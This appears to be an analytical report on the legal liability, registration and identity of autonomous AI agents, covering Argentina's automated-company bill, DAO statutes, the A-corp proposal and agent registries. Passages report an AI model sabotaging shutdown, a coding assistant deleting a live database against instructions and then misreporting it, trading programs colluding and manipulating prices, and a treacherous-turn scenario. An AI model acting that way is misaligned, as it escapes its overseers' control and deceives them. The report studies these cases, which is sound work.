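LoPucki's argument is weakened by the fact that a criminal agent doesn't need a company. It can hold cryptocurrency and rent servers without one, and registering creates a public record and an address for court papers. Honest deployers who want contracts and bank accounts may have more use for a company than criminals do. This answers only part of LoPucki's case, since human criminals register companies because a company looks legitimate. But it suggests that banning algorithmic companies would remove one way for a criminal agent to look legitimate without stopping it from operating.

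The claim about competition also needs qualifying, because the place of registration decides who may run a company but not whether it can open a bank account or use an exchange elsewhere. European banks must identify the people behind a customer wherever the customer is registered. Countries with weak rules can also face pressure from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. The United States, however, has recently moved in the direction that worried LoPucki. A 2021 law required most small companies to report their human owners and controllers, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

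### Statutes for decentralised organisations

Some American states already compete to register organisations that run partly on code. The Ooki DAO case gave people who vote with an organisation's tokens good reason to want limited liability, and several legislatures have offered it. Vermont created a blockchain-based LLC in 2018. Wyoming passed a fuller statute for decentralised autonomous organisations in 2021, and Tennessee and Utah followed.

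A Wyoming DAO is a kind of LLC that must identify itself as a DAO in its name and have a registered agent in the state. The 2021 law allowed a DAO to be "algorithmically managed", with smart contracts making its decisions. A 2022 amendment replaced this with management by the members, or by the members and the smart contracts together. The smart contracts must be changeable, so the unchangeable ones in the Tornado Cash case wouldn't qualify. A DAO dissolves if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year.

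These rules don't suit an abandoned agent very well. The website agent works every day, so the rule on inactivity wouldn't apply to it. The statute is written for companies with members who can direct the business or repair the code, but the deployer could be the only member and never look at the agent. The statute doesn't require anyone to check that updates are tested, and it doesn't require insurance.

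In 2024 Wyoming added the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, which needs at least 100 members and can't pay dividends. It would suit a large group of token holders much better than one firm with one agent. The Marshall Islands has let DAOs register as LLCs since 2022 and asks for the identity of anyone with roughly a quarter or more of the votes. All of these forms protect groups of people who use software to make decisions together, and none was designed for an agent with no humans behind it.

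### Argentina's automated company

Argentina's government has gone further by proposing a legal category for companies that AI agents operate. On 29 May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to rewrite the country's 1972 company law, according to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The bill, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), has become famous for its AI provisions, although most of it concerns ordinary matters such as capital, accounts and registration.

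Article 14 defines an automated company as a company of any existing type that conducts its business through autonomous algorithmic systems or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. The founding document must declare this, and the company's name must include the word "Automatizada". The article also makes the company liable to third parties, with its own assets, for damage its algorithms or agents cause.

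The liability sentence doesn't mention carelessness or defects, so the most natural reading is that the victim need only show that the company's agent caused the damage. This would fit Argentina's Civil and Commercial Code, which already imposes strict liability for risky things and activities. A court could still decide that Article 14 identifies who pays without removing the need to prove fault, so clearer wording would prevent some litigation.

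The definition may also be easy to escape. A company that employs one person to answer emails arguably needs human staff for its ordinary operation, so it wouldn't count as automated. If Article 14 imposes stricter liability than the general law, a company could avoid it cheaply by hiring someone part-time.

Lawyers told CNA in July 2026 that, despite the definition, an automated company would still need a human administrator to oversee it. The administrator could use AI to make decisions but would have to supervise the results. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, compared automated companies to supermarkets that already operate without cashiers. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a centre for corporate governance at the University of Delaware, called the proposal bold but thought that removing human agency altogether would have been "too wild a first step".

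The company must also have an owner. Under Article 1, a company exists when one or more persons undertake to contribute to a business, and Article 10 requires the founding document to identify them. They needn't be human, because Article 24 lets one company be the sole member of another. The section on relations between companies omits the present law's ban on forming companies through reciprocal shareholdings, so Bayern's pair of companies that own each other might be possible here. But the pair would still need a human administrator, and a judge could disregard the arrangement if it frustrated other people's rights.

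### The autonomous organisation and its promoter

The bill also creates a new type of company for DAOs. The definition, quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, covers organisations that operate wholly or partly autonomously under the rules in their founding document or protocol (the code that runs them). An ordinary company that merely keeps its records on a blockchain doesn't qualify. Members' shares can take the form of tokens.

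This is the more autonomous of the two forms, but it has stricter rules about people. Article 260 requires human administrators, and their appointment and departure go on the public register. The protocol must prevent anyone from acquiring tokens without first being identified. Ricardo Mihura Estrada, a former president of Bitcoin Argentina, told CNA that this would be difficult for an industry built around anonymity. The government replied that anonymous DAOs could continue outside the new system, but without its legal benefits.

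A DAO's own assets would cover its debts and any damage its protocol caused. An administrator would be personally liable for intentional harm, abusing their powers, and breaking the law or the organisation's rules.

Another human, the promoter, signs the founding document and organises the registration. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reports that the promoter has unlimited liability for the organisation's obligations "at formation". Once the organisation is properly registered, it takes over those obligations and the promoter is free of them. The rule therefore protects people who deal with a DAO before registration, but a stranger harmed by the DAO three years later could not hold the promoter liable merely for having been the promoter.

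The provision that comes closest to addressing abandoned agents would require a DAO to dissolve if it permanently lost access to its protocol through no fault of its members. An agent that accidentally locked everyone out would therefore lose its company. But the provision would not cover a deployer who deliberately destroyed every copy of the key, which is the case where dissolution would be most useful.

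| Form | Members | Human manager | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayern's LLC | None, if his reading is right | None | The company |
| Wyoming DAO | At least one | Not required, though members share in management | The company |
| Argentine automated company | At least one, possibly another company | Required | The company |
| Argentine DAO | Identified token holders | Required | The company, and the promoter for obligations before registration |

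### Milei, Harari and Kargieman

Milei introduced the idea to foreign readers in a *Financial Times* article in June 2026. He described companies without human employees, whose agents or robots would "exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments", and said Argentina was open for business. Stanciuc describes the proposed entity as a "non-human corporation" that could hold assets and sign contracts by itself, and would not need human shareholders.

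The bill supports this only in a narrow sense. A shareholder can be another company, as in most countries, but a company must still have shareholders and a human administrator. The bill also gives no legal personality to an AI system. Under Article 14 the legal person is the company, as it would be in any other line of business. The EFE news agency's Pessarini, in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, reports that the bill does give AI systems legal personality, and quotes a critic, Oscar Soria, who calls legal personality for an autonomous AI irresponsible and dangerous.

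The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned in response to Milei that giving AI too much power may make companies less accountable. This objection is serious even if every automated company has a human administrator. Employees can refuse an illegal order or report it to the police, and a prosecutor can question them afterwards. A company with one administrator and thousands of agents has far fewer such people. The administrator also can't review each decision without giving up the savings that made automation attractive.

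There is a reasonable case for Milei's side too. Companies already use AI agents, and a clear rule that the company pays for any harm its agents cause is better than arguing about whose act it was. His government also hopes the bill will attract investment. Maria Gisele Cano, a corporate lawyer, told CNA that she had received more than a dozen inquiries and that the bill would give such businesses a more predictable framework. Lan Xuezhao, who invests in AI start-ups, doubted that the bill alone would make Argentina an AI hub, because that depends mostly on whether talented people move there.

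Harari's objection is stronger against Milei's article than against the bill, because the article promised something close to a company without people. But the government's stated aim fits LoPucki's prediction fairly well. A spokesperson's representative told CNA that the purpose was to make Argentina "an attractive jurisdiction for the establishment of automated companies". So far, competition to attract these companies has not led the government to drop the requirements to have a human administrator and identify token holders.

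Emiliano Kargieman, chief executive of the satellite company Satellogic, wrote the academic work behind the proposal. According to Pessarini, his version included insurance, supervisory bodies, a committee of jointly liable humans, and an off switch. She reports that the government's bill doesn't specify these safeguards, and quotes the AI specialist Maximiliano Firtman, who called it "un delirio" (madness).

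The government kept the part of Kargieman's idea that makes automated companies easier to form but left out most of what would have made them safer for outsiders. A human administrator partly replaces the committee, but an administrator who is liable only for their own misconduct has much less reason to be careful than one who shares liability for the company's debts. Nothing replaces the insurance. Article 30 lets the members choose the company's capital freely, so an automated company can start with almost nothing and have too little to compensate its victims. Article 7 keeps financial information out of the public register, so outsiders can't use the register to check how much capital a company has.

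Investors also get generous protection under Article 36. Someone who funds the company through a contract that may later convert into shares isn't liable for the company's debts before it converts, unless they acted with intent or defrauded creditors. Qu and colleagues, by contrast, propose holding an agent's financial backers liable.

### The bill's progress

The bill has moved slowly. The Senate's committee on general legislation first discussed it in late June 2026, when the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, presented it. The committee met again in August, more than 40 days later. La Nación's *Senado* reported that the government hoped to finish the committee stage at the next meeting. El Día's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* reported that the committee's chair later called another meeting to hear more experts. Pessarini found the bill still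 in committee on 27 September. Neither chamber is known to have voted on it since, so it is not law.

Much of the opposition has little to do with AI. Ricardo Nissen, a former head of the national company regulator, told the senators that the bill's main purpose was to ensure that business owners were not held responsible for anything. Officials from the provinces of La Pampa and La Rioja objected that the bill would take over provincial powers, and Senado de Corrientes' *Resolución Nº 14* asks that province's national senators to protect those powers. Matías Álvarez, the head of Argentina's financial intelligence unit, supported the bill because it would give investigators direct access to company information.

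The safeguards could still return. El Litoral's *El Senado retomó el debate por la reforma integral* lists Kargieman among the experts invited to the August meeting. A separate lower-house bill, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and DAOs and has "human responsibility" in its title.

### Who would pay for the accident in Argentina

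Suppose the bill had already been law and the deployer had registered the website agent as an automated company, with the deployer's firm as its only member. The company would own the $30,000. The business that lost its records could sue the company at its registered electronic address, where notices are binding even if nobody reads them. Article 14 would make the company liable, and if the court treated this as strict liability, the business wouldn't have to show that a person had been careless.

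In variant A, the solvent firm would probably keep its money because Article 18 limits members' liability to the capital they have promised. If the firm had promised $4,000 and paid in only the minimum of a quarter, it would owe another $3,000, bringing the victim's recovery to $33,000. The bill makes this protection easy to find, though a firm can already get similar protection by putting an agent in an ordinary subsidiary.

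The victim may still be able to hold the company's members liable. Article 3 preserves the personal liability of members who took part in what happened, according to their involvement and knowledge. This would be of little use against a firm that hadn't looked at the agent since spring. The same article lets a court disregard the company if somebody uses it to frustrate other people's rights, even without proof of intent to defraud or harm. The victim could make a good argument for this if the firm had withdrawn the earnings every month to keep the wallet empty, but the article also requires judges to interpret the exception narrowly.

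The victim would have a better chance suing the human administrator. An administrator who had ignored the agent for months would have neglected the supervision the bill requires. The victim would still have to show that proper supervision would have prevented the accident, which is as hard as under ordinary negligence law. Even if the victim won, few individuals could pay $470,000, and a firm that expected trouble might choose an administrator who owned very little.

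In variant B, where the firm is bankrupt, the automated company would help the victim. The firm's creditors could seize the firm's shares in the company, but the company's own creditors, including the victim, would be paid first. The victim could therefore recover up to $30,000, as it could if the agent were a legal person, and no new legal status would be needed.

In variant C, the anonymous deployer would have to give a name to register, so they probably wouldn't register, and the bill would do nothing for the victim. A deployer might instead use a front man. Articles 20 and 21 forbid this and make both the front man and the hidden owner liable without limit once the company's assets run out, and the victim would at least have the front man's name to start with. A deployer might also register each of the four copies as a separate company with $7,500, and the victim would then have to persuade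 a judge to disregard the legal separation between the companies.

Kargieman's safeguards would change variants A and B much more. Full insurance would pay the whole $500,000, though premiums that reflected the risk would probably have put the company out of business before the accident. A jointly liable committee would have a strong reason to insist on testing, although its members would want to be paid for the risk or insured against it. The off switch would help least, because the update did its damage in one night and someone would have had to be watching to use the switch in time.

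Since companies can trade across borders, the victims may well be outside Argentina. They could often sue where the damage happened, and the court there would normally apply local law to the accident. But courts generally apply the law of the place of registration to decide whether a company's members are liable for its debts. A business in Ohio could win its case at home and find that Argentine law still protected the firm behind the agent.

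## Deciding which agent did it

If a deployer registered the four copies in variant C as four companies, a court would at least know how many defendants there were. Without registration, that number is unclear. The victim knows that a program installed the faulty update, but has to decide whether to sue the copy that did it, all four copies, or something else.

### Why an agent is hard to name

A court can identify a human defendant by their body, which persists from the accident to the judgment. No part of an AI agent identifies it as reliably. The model may be serving thousands of unrelated agents. The server belongs to a host, which may run something else on it next week. Two copies of an agent can hold the same private key, and a running program may last only a few seconds.

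Suppose the copy that installed the update then creates a duplicate with the same memory and half the money. Both now have a record of skipping the test. If the copy had instead created a short-lived helper program to install the update, the program that made the mistake would no longer exist. Two copies can also merge by combining their customer lists and wallets and shutting one copy down. And an agent can replace its model, instructions and code one at a time until nothing remains of the program that did the damage.

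Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) illustrate the problem in *How to Count AIs* with a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' models, and the new set-up turns out to use a defence contractor's network without permission. According to the homeowner's assistant, a particular build of Claude approved the connection, but nobody admits to running it, and the agents that scanned the nearby networks no longer exist. A court would get a different number of AI actors by counting models than by counting copies, and could not tell from either number whom to hold responsible.

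### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. *Thin identity* reliably links an agent's act to the human or firm behind it. *Thick identity* distinguishes one lasting agent with coherent goals from others, so that a penalty falls on the right agent. In variant A, the victim knows which firm launched the agent, so thin identity is already established. In variant C, neither kind is established.

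Thin identity is the more familiar problem, and banks deal with a version of it when they check their customers' identities. But anyone who uses an agent might have to pay for what it does, so most users have some reason to make their agents hard to trace. Starting another copy of a model is also far easier than stealing a person's identity.

Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will need thick identity too, because the human may be dead, abroad or unable to pay, and even a careful human can't foresee or watch every decision an agent makes. They compare the agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. It would be perverse if the law could punish only Walmart, which may have had no warning, and not the employee, who could have chosen not to kill.

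This argument suits self-funding agents well, since they may be unsupervised. It is weaker for the decision to launch one, because the deployer fully controls that decision and the deployer's own liability could still influence it.

Arbel and colleagues use the example of twins, Anna and Betty, to show why a penalty needs the right target. Whenever either twin behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. In one version, Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, so punishing Anna does nothing to restrain Betty. In another, each twin is satisfied as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to whatever Betty does, and may give Betty all her money so that no court can take it. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first version and as one in the second. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law must draw boundaries between AI agents according to the structure of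 the agents' goals.

### One copy's $7,500 or all $30,000

In variant C, one of the four copies installed the update, and each copy has $7,500. Suppose the law let the victim claim against the agent's money. The claim should reach all $30,000 if the copies are like the cooperating twins, but only the $7,500 held by the copy that installed the update if they are like the indifferent twins.

Deterrence is weaker if an accident costs the group only one wallet. A copy's $1,250 of yearly tests then save an average of just $150, compared with $600 if an accident costs all four wallets. Even $600 isn't enough to make testing worthwhile, but taking all four wallets removes the advantage the agent gained by splitting up. If a court always limited payment to one wallet, the group would also have a reason to give its riskiest jobs to its poorest copy.

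Taking all four wallets works less well if each copy cares only about its own balance. Testing would still save a copy only $150 a year, because its own accident can't cost it more than $7,500. It would also expect to lose about $560 a year to the other three copies' accidents, which it couldn't prevent. The victim would recover more money, but a copy that skips its tests would have no extra reason to be careful.

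You can't tell which case this is from the copies' code alone. Four copies told to "increase the balance of your own wallet" have identical instructions but competing goals, while four copies told to increase their combined income share one goal. Philosophers call the first kind of goal indexical because its meaning depends on who holds it. Arbel and colleagues give the example of an AI that wants to be the one that helps the user, and would not be satisfied if a copy did so.

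A court would therefore need other evidence, starting with the deployer's instructions, if a host had preserved them, and payments between the wallets. Copies that regularly cover one another's bills without asking for repayment look like one agent, especially if they pass surplus income to a shared wallet. An expert could also run a preserved copy in isolation and test whether it would spend $100 to save another copy $500, but a copy that understood the purpose of the test would have a good reason to refuse. Arbel and colleagues warn that two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one.

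Arbel and colleagues also cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models care about their copies. It may, but being told that the shutdown was permanent could also explain the increase. A judge certainly couldn't tell from this result whether these four copies cared about one another.

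It would be more practical for the court to presume that copies that one deployer launched or funded are a single agent unless somebody proves otherwise. Common funding is a better basis for the presumption than common code, because thousands of unrelated people may run the same open-source program.

It may be simpler to look at who owns the coins. If they legally belong to the deployer, a judgment against that unknown person can reach all $30,000 in the four wallets, whatever the copies' goals are. The number of agents matters mainly if the law makes the agent itself the defendant or lets the victim claim only against the wallet of the copy at fault.

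Courts sometimes look at a whole business even when it is divided into separate legal persons. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court rejected an injured pedestrian's claim against the owner personally as pleaded, but accepted that the companies might be liable together if they were really one enterprise.

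### How an A-corp would work

To avoid much of this counting, Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans would own and AI agents would run. Its owners would have to disclose their names, and a change of ownership would take effect only when it appeared on a public record. Unlike Argentina's automated company, an A-corp would not need a human administrator.

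A digital certificate would connect the company to its agents' acts. The owner would give an AI manager a private key, which the manager would use to sign every contract and company payment. The manager could also issue tokens, which are digital permissions with limits on time, amount or type of action. The website agent's manager might let one helper install updates on a single site until midnight without spending any money, and let another buy tools for up to $100. The manager could cancel either token at any time.

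This would leave a trail from a helper's token back to the manager's key, the company and its human owners. The law would treat everything the helper did with the company's credentials as the company's own act, so the company couldn't escape liability by arguing that the helper had exceeded its authority, as an ordinary employer sometimes can.

A public registry would list each A-corp, its owners and its public keys, and could also list the limits on each key. A customer's software would check a signature against the registry in a fraction of a second, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine. Arbel and colleagues think a blockchain is unnecessary for this and probably a mistake, because they want to connect agents to known people through a public authority.

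The owners would normally have limited liability, but they could be personally liable if they had directed the harmful act, been negligent themselves, or given the company too little capital. Arbel and colleagues chose limited liability partly to encourage people to register, and would reconsider it if experience showed that owners should pay more.

They nevertheless doubt that enough people would register voluntarily, for four reasons:

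- **Strangers:** the victim of an accident never had the chance to choose a registered agent.
- **Deception:** an agent can lie about who it is or present false credentials.
- **Complicity:** a money launderer or a buyer of illegal goods may prefer to deal with an anonymous agent.
- **Wilful blindness:** honest businesses may avoid checking because checks cost money and might turn up something they would have to act on.

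They would therefore eventually require agents to use a registered A-corp for public-facing actions, and require businesses to verify the credentials. A customer could confirm that an agent was registered without learning its owner's name. Penalties for businesses that failed to check might include joint liability. A milder version would apply only in riskier fields, such as finance, healthcare and driving.

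In variants A and B, the victim would do about as well as under Argentina's bill, recovering up to $30,000 from the company but probably little more. The anonymous deployer in variant C would not register, so the agent might struggle to find a host or customers. If it found them anyway, joint liability could give the victim someone to sue who can be located, possibly the small business that hired the agent.

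Arbel and colleagues write that without the certificate, an A-corp has legally done nothing. That rule works for contracts and payments, but it leaves a gap for accidents, because an agent can skip a test without signing anything. If the agent had logged in to the customer's site with an ordinary password, its A-corp could argue that the update wasn't a corporate act. The law could close this gap by also treating harm an agent does in the course of the company's business as the company's act, or by requiring websites to accept only signed updates.

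### The argument from scarce resources

The certificate provides thin identity fairly directly. The claim about thick identity is bolder: Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to become coherent agents without anyone having to discover what goals the AIs inside them have. The argument runs as follows:

1. An AI agent needs resources, above all computing power, to achieve its goals.
2. The agents running an A-corp hold those resources through the company, and anyone with full control of its key can spend them.
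3. A manager therefore has a strong reason to share full control only with AIs whose goals match its own, and to give others narrow permissions.
4. Managers who misjudge this will see their companies' money wasted, and those companies will run out of computing power and close.
5. The companies that survive will therefore tend to act as single agents with coherent goals.
6. Damages would take away money that these agents need, so they will take care to avoid liability.

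Premise 3 relies on incentives, and premise 4 relies on selection in case the incentives fail. Suppose one copy of a model wants to book a flight to Istanbul and another wants to book one to Copenhagen. The copy that controls the A-corp might let the other copy look up taxis to the airport but not buy tickets. If it shared full control, both copies might rush to spend the money first, and the A-corp would fail.

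Premise 2 depends heavily on the legal mandate, because an agent can already hold cryptocurrency without a company. Arbel and colleagues reply that sellers of computing would prefer customers whose contracts they can enforce. That may be true of large purchases on credit, but a host paid $3 in stablecoins before each day's service has little need for a court.

Premise 3 assumes that control of the key shows whose goals guide the company. But an outside agent could pose as a customer and talk the manager into a dangerous update. The certificate would correctly show that the manager's A-corp authorised it, but the penalty would fall on the A-corp while the outsider lost nothing, as in Betty's case. Managers would have a reason to guard against such tricks, and the most gullible companies would fail, but the outsider could move on to another company.

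An A-corp expecting a judgment could also move its money before a court takes it, for example by paying $29,000 for "consulting" to a second A-corp that the same agents controlled. Courts can undo many transfers that debtors make to cheat their creditors. The registry would help if both companies had the same human owner, but less if the second company was abroad or had a front man as its owner.

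An agent might also create a new A-corp for every copy. Arbel and colleagues answer in a footnote that registration and capital cost money and that too many companies would make operating harder. They point out that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But firms do divide risky businesses into smaller companies, as the taxi owner did, and software could run 20 companies with much less paperwork than a person. Arbel and colleagues also promise a reply on criminals who switch identities, but their section on objections doesn't return to it.

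Step 6 is the weakest, because an agent can have goals that don't depend on the company's survival. An agent whose task is to win one auction on Friday needs its A-corp only until Friday. According to another footnote, the human owner might take all the profits and close the company if the owner's and the AI's goals differ. An AI that expected this would have less reason to protect the company's money. The footnote suggests an owner might instead let the AIs spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary.

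Selection can also favour carelessness. With only $30,000 at stake, an A-corp that skipped the website agent's tests would be $2,600 a year better off on average, and about 35% of careless A-corps would go ten years without an accident. These companies could be coherent and respond rationally to liability, and still not test their updates. Making them careful would require enough capital or insurance to put more money at stake, but Arbel and colleagues don't propose a minimum for either.

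### Anthropomorphism, betrayal and loss of human power

Arbel and colleagues say the proposal does not depend on AIs having desires or fearing punishment, because they use words such as "want" only to describe behaviour. For the law's purposes, they argue, an agent has a goal if it adapts its actions in ways that tend to bring about some result, even if it feels nothing. Their example is the parasitic dodder vine, which grows towards the host plants it prefers. This is a good answer to the philosophical objection that AIs have no desires, but it leaves open how reliably real agents respond to legal penalties.

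A more serious worry is that an AI will behave well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals openly, which AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn. An A-corp could help such an AI build up money in the meantime. Arbel and colleagues answer that the AI would seek resources anyway, and that authorities can legally monitor and confiscate an A-corp's assets. A lawful way to build wealth also makes rebellion less attractive, and other A-corps that profit from a stable legal order would have a reason to help defend that order.

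The point about visibility is persuasive when an agent betrays its owners while most of its money is still within reach. But an agent planning a sudden betrayal would probably move its money first. The other A-corps may also help less than they appear to, because many could run on the same model and share hidden goals. Arbel and colleagues do mention that voters could require more variety in how companies train models.

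The third objection is that A-corps would gradually come to control most of the economy and leave people with little influence. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies. They add that governments could tax A-corps and share the proceeds, and that people would keep the power to vote and regulate. The comparison is fair, and A-corps would have human owners in any case. But the argument depends on governments still being able to tax and regulate companies that had become much richer and more capable than the governments themselves, and part of the objection is that governments might lose that ability.

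### What identifiers and registries prove

Simpler schemes aim to identify agents without creating a new kind of company. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID that combines a unique string with information such as safety tests, past incidents or the name of the company running the system. The paper compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the aircraft's maintenance history.

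Each ID would belong to an "instance", roughly one user's session with an AI system, which is much narrower than an agent with lasting goals. The four copies in variant C would have at least four IDs, and probably many more over three years. But IDs could also record which instance created which, so an investigator might trace all four copies to a common ancestor.

Someone who receives an ID must know that nobody altered it, that its claimed author issued it, and that it belongs to this particular instance. Digital signatures can help with these checks, but the recipient must also trust the author. That is easier when a known company runs the AI than when an agent runs published weights on a rented server and issues its own ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users. Chan and colleagues recommend only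 limited experiments, and would let instances without an ID keep using services, perhaps with limits on how often they could make financial transactions.

*AICID* (2026) describes an identifier for AI systems that write scientific papers. The human operator has to log in with an ORCID, the identifier that many researchers already use, so a journal that found invented data would know whom to contact. This simple form of thin identity shows who registered the AI, but can't show whether that person still controls it three years later.

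ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, has been live on Ethereum since 29 January 2026. Anyone can create a record for an agent and link it to a file that describes the agent's services. The record is a token that its owner can sell or give away. Whoever sets a new payment address must prove control of it with a signature, and transferring the token clears the address. The system can therefore prove which key controls a record and a wallet, but not which human controls the key or whether the same program is still running.

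By 13 May 2026, the three blockchains covered in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* together had about 173,000 registrations. Only 3 percent on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid file and at least one working service address. In an earlier sample of the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, 2,144 had a link to a file, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) could retrieve structured details for only 72.

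ERC-8004 also lets customers rate agents. It bars owners from rating their own agents, but they can get around this by using another address. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that faking a reputation typically cost about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Depending on the blockchain, it flagged 59 to 91 percent of reviewers as probable fakes acting together. Removing their reviews left 87 percent of the rated agents on Base with no valid feedback. The standard also provides for independent checks of an agent's work, which would be much more useful than ratings, but these weren't yet running on any of the three main networks.

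*Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, service address, model version, authority over a wallet, permitted tasks and past behaviour. None of the schemes reliably proves all of these. More standards are being developed, including one that gives each agent a risk score from 0 to 100. However, *Toward Web 4.0* found that only 2 of the 13 Ethereum standards aimed directly at AI agents had been finalised.

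| Scheme | What it can prove | What it can't prove | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI IDs (Chan and colleagues) | Who vouches for an instance, and perhaps which instance created it | Whether copies share goals | No general system known |
| AICID | Which researcher registered an AI author | Whether that person still controls it | A proposed design |
| ERC-8004 | Which key controls a record and payment wallet | Who holds the key, or whether the agent works | About 173,000 registrations, mostly placeholders |
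| A-corp | Which company's key authorised an act, and who owns the company | Whose goals lay behind the act | None, since it needs new law |

If the copies in variant C had ERC-8004 records, the victim might find that one wallet had registered all four, though it would still not learn the deployer's name. The shared wallet would be useful evidence of a common deployer, but not proof, because some platforms register agents in bulk and then distribute them to different users. On Ethereum, the top 1 percent of wallets own 58.5 percent of all registered agents, and many of those agents may have nothing else in common.

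## Whether penalties and the need to earn change an agent's behaviour

Charging damages to the right party prevents future accidents only if the prospect of losing money makes someone more careful. The calculations for the website agent assumed that it would weigh the cost of a test against the damages it expected to pay. It is uncertain whether real agents do this.

### What deterrence requires

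A penalty deters when the prospect of it changes a decision. Arbel and colleagues give two requirements. The penalty must hinder the agent's goal, and the agent must learn of it while it is operating. The agent doesn't need any respect for the law. But an agent can know about a penalty and still ignore it, so a fuller list would require the agent to:

- know that a rule exists and covers what it is about to do
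- expect somebody to notice a breach and trace it back
- stand to lose something its goal depends on
- act on these expectations consistently

The website agent could fail on any of these. It might reasonably expect that nobody would trace a faulty update to it. If its instructions are to finish tonight's updates, losing its wallet next year won't affect its goal. And because a language model bases each decision on the text it is given, an agent that considers liability carefully in one decision may not consider it in a later one, when it has 200 updates to install.

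Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, despite explicit instructions to observe a "code freeze". The assistant then falsely claimed that the data was unrecoverable. A fine might not have helped, since a lack of reasons to obey doesn't seem to have been the problem.

### Three ways a penalty can reduce accidents

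Suppose courts began taking $30,000 from every website agent that destroyed a stranger's data. A running agent might respond by testing more of its updates. A deployer might respond by adding code that blocks untested updates, so the agent's own attitude to risk would hardly matter. Or agents that skip tests might lose their money and shut down, which would make the average agent more careful without any individual agent changing.

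"AI agents respond to incentives" could mean any of these, and each meaning needs different evidence. Only a change in the running agent's choice depends on the four conditions above. A change in design needs a human with something to lose, and there is good evidence that people respond in this way. For example, violations fell among small Texas drillers after the state made them buy insurance. A design change can't help once the deployer has gone, unless the safeguard is already in place.

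Arbel and colleagues rely on selection, expecting badly run A-corps to fail. Selection doesn't require anyone to understand the rule, but it works slowly when accidents are rare, because a careless agent can earn more than a careful one for years.

Arbel and colleagues point out that developers train AI models by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, so responding to incentives is part of how the models are made. That is true, but a model whose behaviour changes when a developer adjusts its weights won't necessarily change its plans when it reads about a fine.

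### How agents respond to costs

Arbel and colleagues argue that agents already adapt to problems. If one tool fails, an agent tries another, and if the hardware is slow, it moves the work to the cloud. They compare this to how *E. coli* bacteria swim towards nutrients and away from toxins. The comparison works well for problems an agent meets immediately, but a court's penalty may come more than a year after the accident, or never, so the agent has to anticipate it from a description.

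Arbel and colleagues have built an interactive simulation for sceptical readers in which language models face changing legal incentives. A visitor can watch an agent change its decision when the expected payoffs change. They offer the simulation as a demonstration, and the passage introducing it doesn't report how many runs were done, which models were used or any measured effect. It is some evidence that agents can respond to penalties, but it doesn't establish how often they do or how large the penalty has to be.

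Research on trading programs offers an example of penalties that may work. The programs use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn higher rewards. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports simulations in which such programs found ways to collude and manipulate prices. According to Knowledge at Wharton, an online publication of the Wharton business school, such collusion can arise when programs punish any program that deviates from the shared pattern, or when they learn the same biases.

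In the version with punishment, the prospect of losing money later deters each program from deviating. But that penalty comes from rivals in the same market, and programs can learn it through repetition. The website agent would get little such practice with courts. In the version with shared biases, programs can look as if a threat is restraining them when there is no threat, so good behaviour alone doesn't prove that deterrence is working.

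### Byrd's trading program

In a pump-and-dump scheme, someone who owns shares makes false or exaggerated claims to raise their price and then sells. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), David Byrd, a computer scientist at Bowdoin College, examined whether a trading program could learn something similar without being told to. Byrd built a simulated market that replayed five days of real Nasdaq orders for nine securities.

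About every 30 seconds, the program chose how much to buy or sell and a "sentiment" from extremely negative to extremely positive. A small language model, Llama 3.2, turned that sentiment into a social media post. Another trader read a sample of posts roughly once a minute and traded according to their overall mood. The program's only instruction was to maximise its reward, the percentage change in its portfolio's value, and it had no information about what its actions meant.

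Byrd ran 360 trials, and the program posted in half of them. Posting raised its mean daily profit on seven of the nine securities. Its average across all nine rose by 50 percent, from about $533 to $803. The other trader's losses grew by 14 percent.

The 50 percent figure is uncertain. Byrd measured it on the same market data that the program had trained on, and profits varied greatly between trials. A rough calculation from the published figures, treating the trials as independent, gives the $270 gain a standard error of about $200, so the gain could be due to chance. The other trader also lost only about $2.50 more per day. If the posts did cause the gain, nearly all of the money must have come from the replayed orders, and the people who originally placed them couldn't react.

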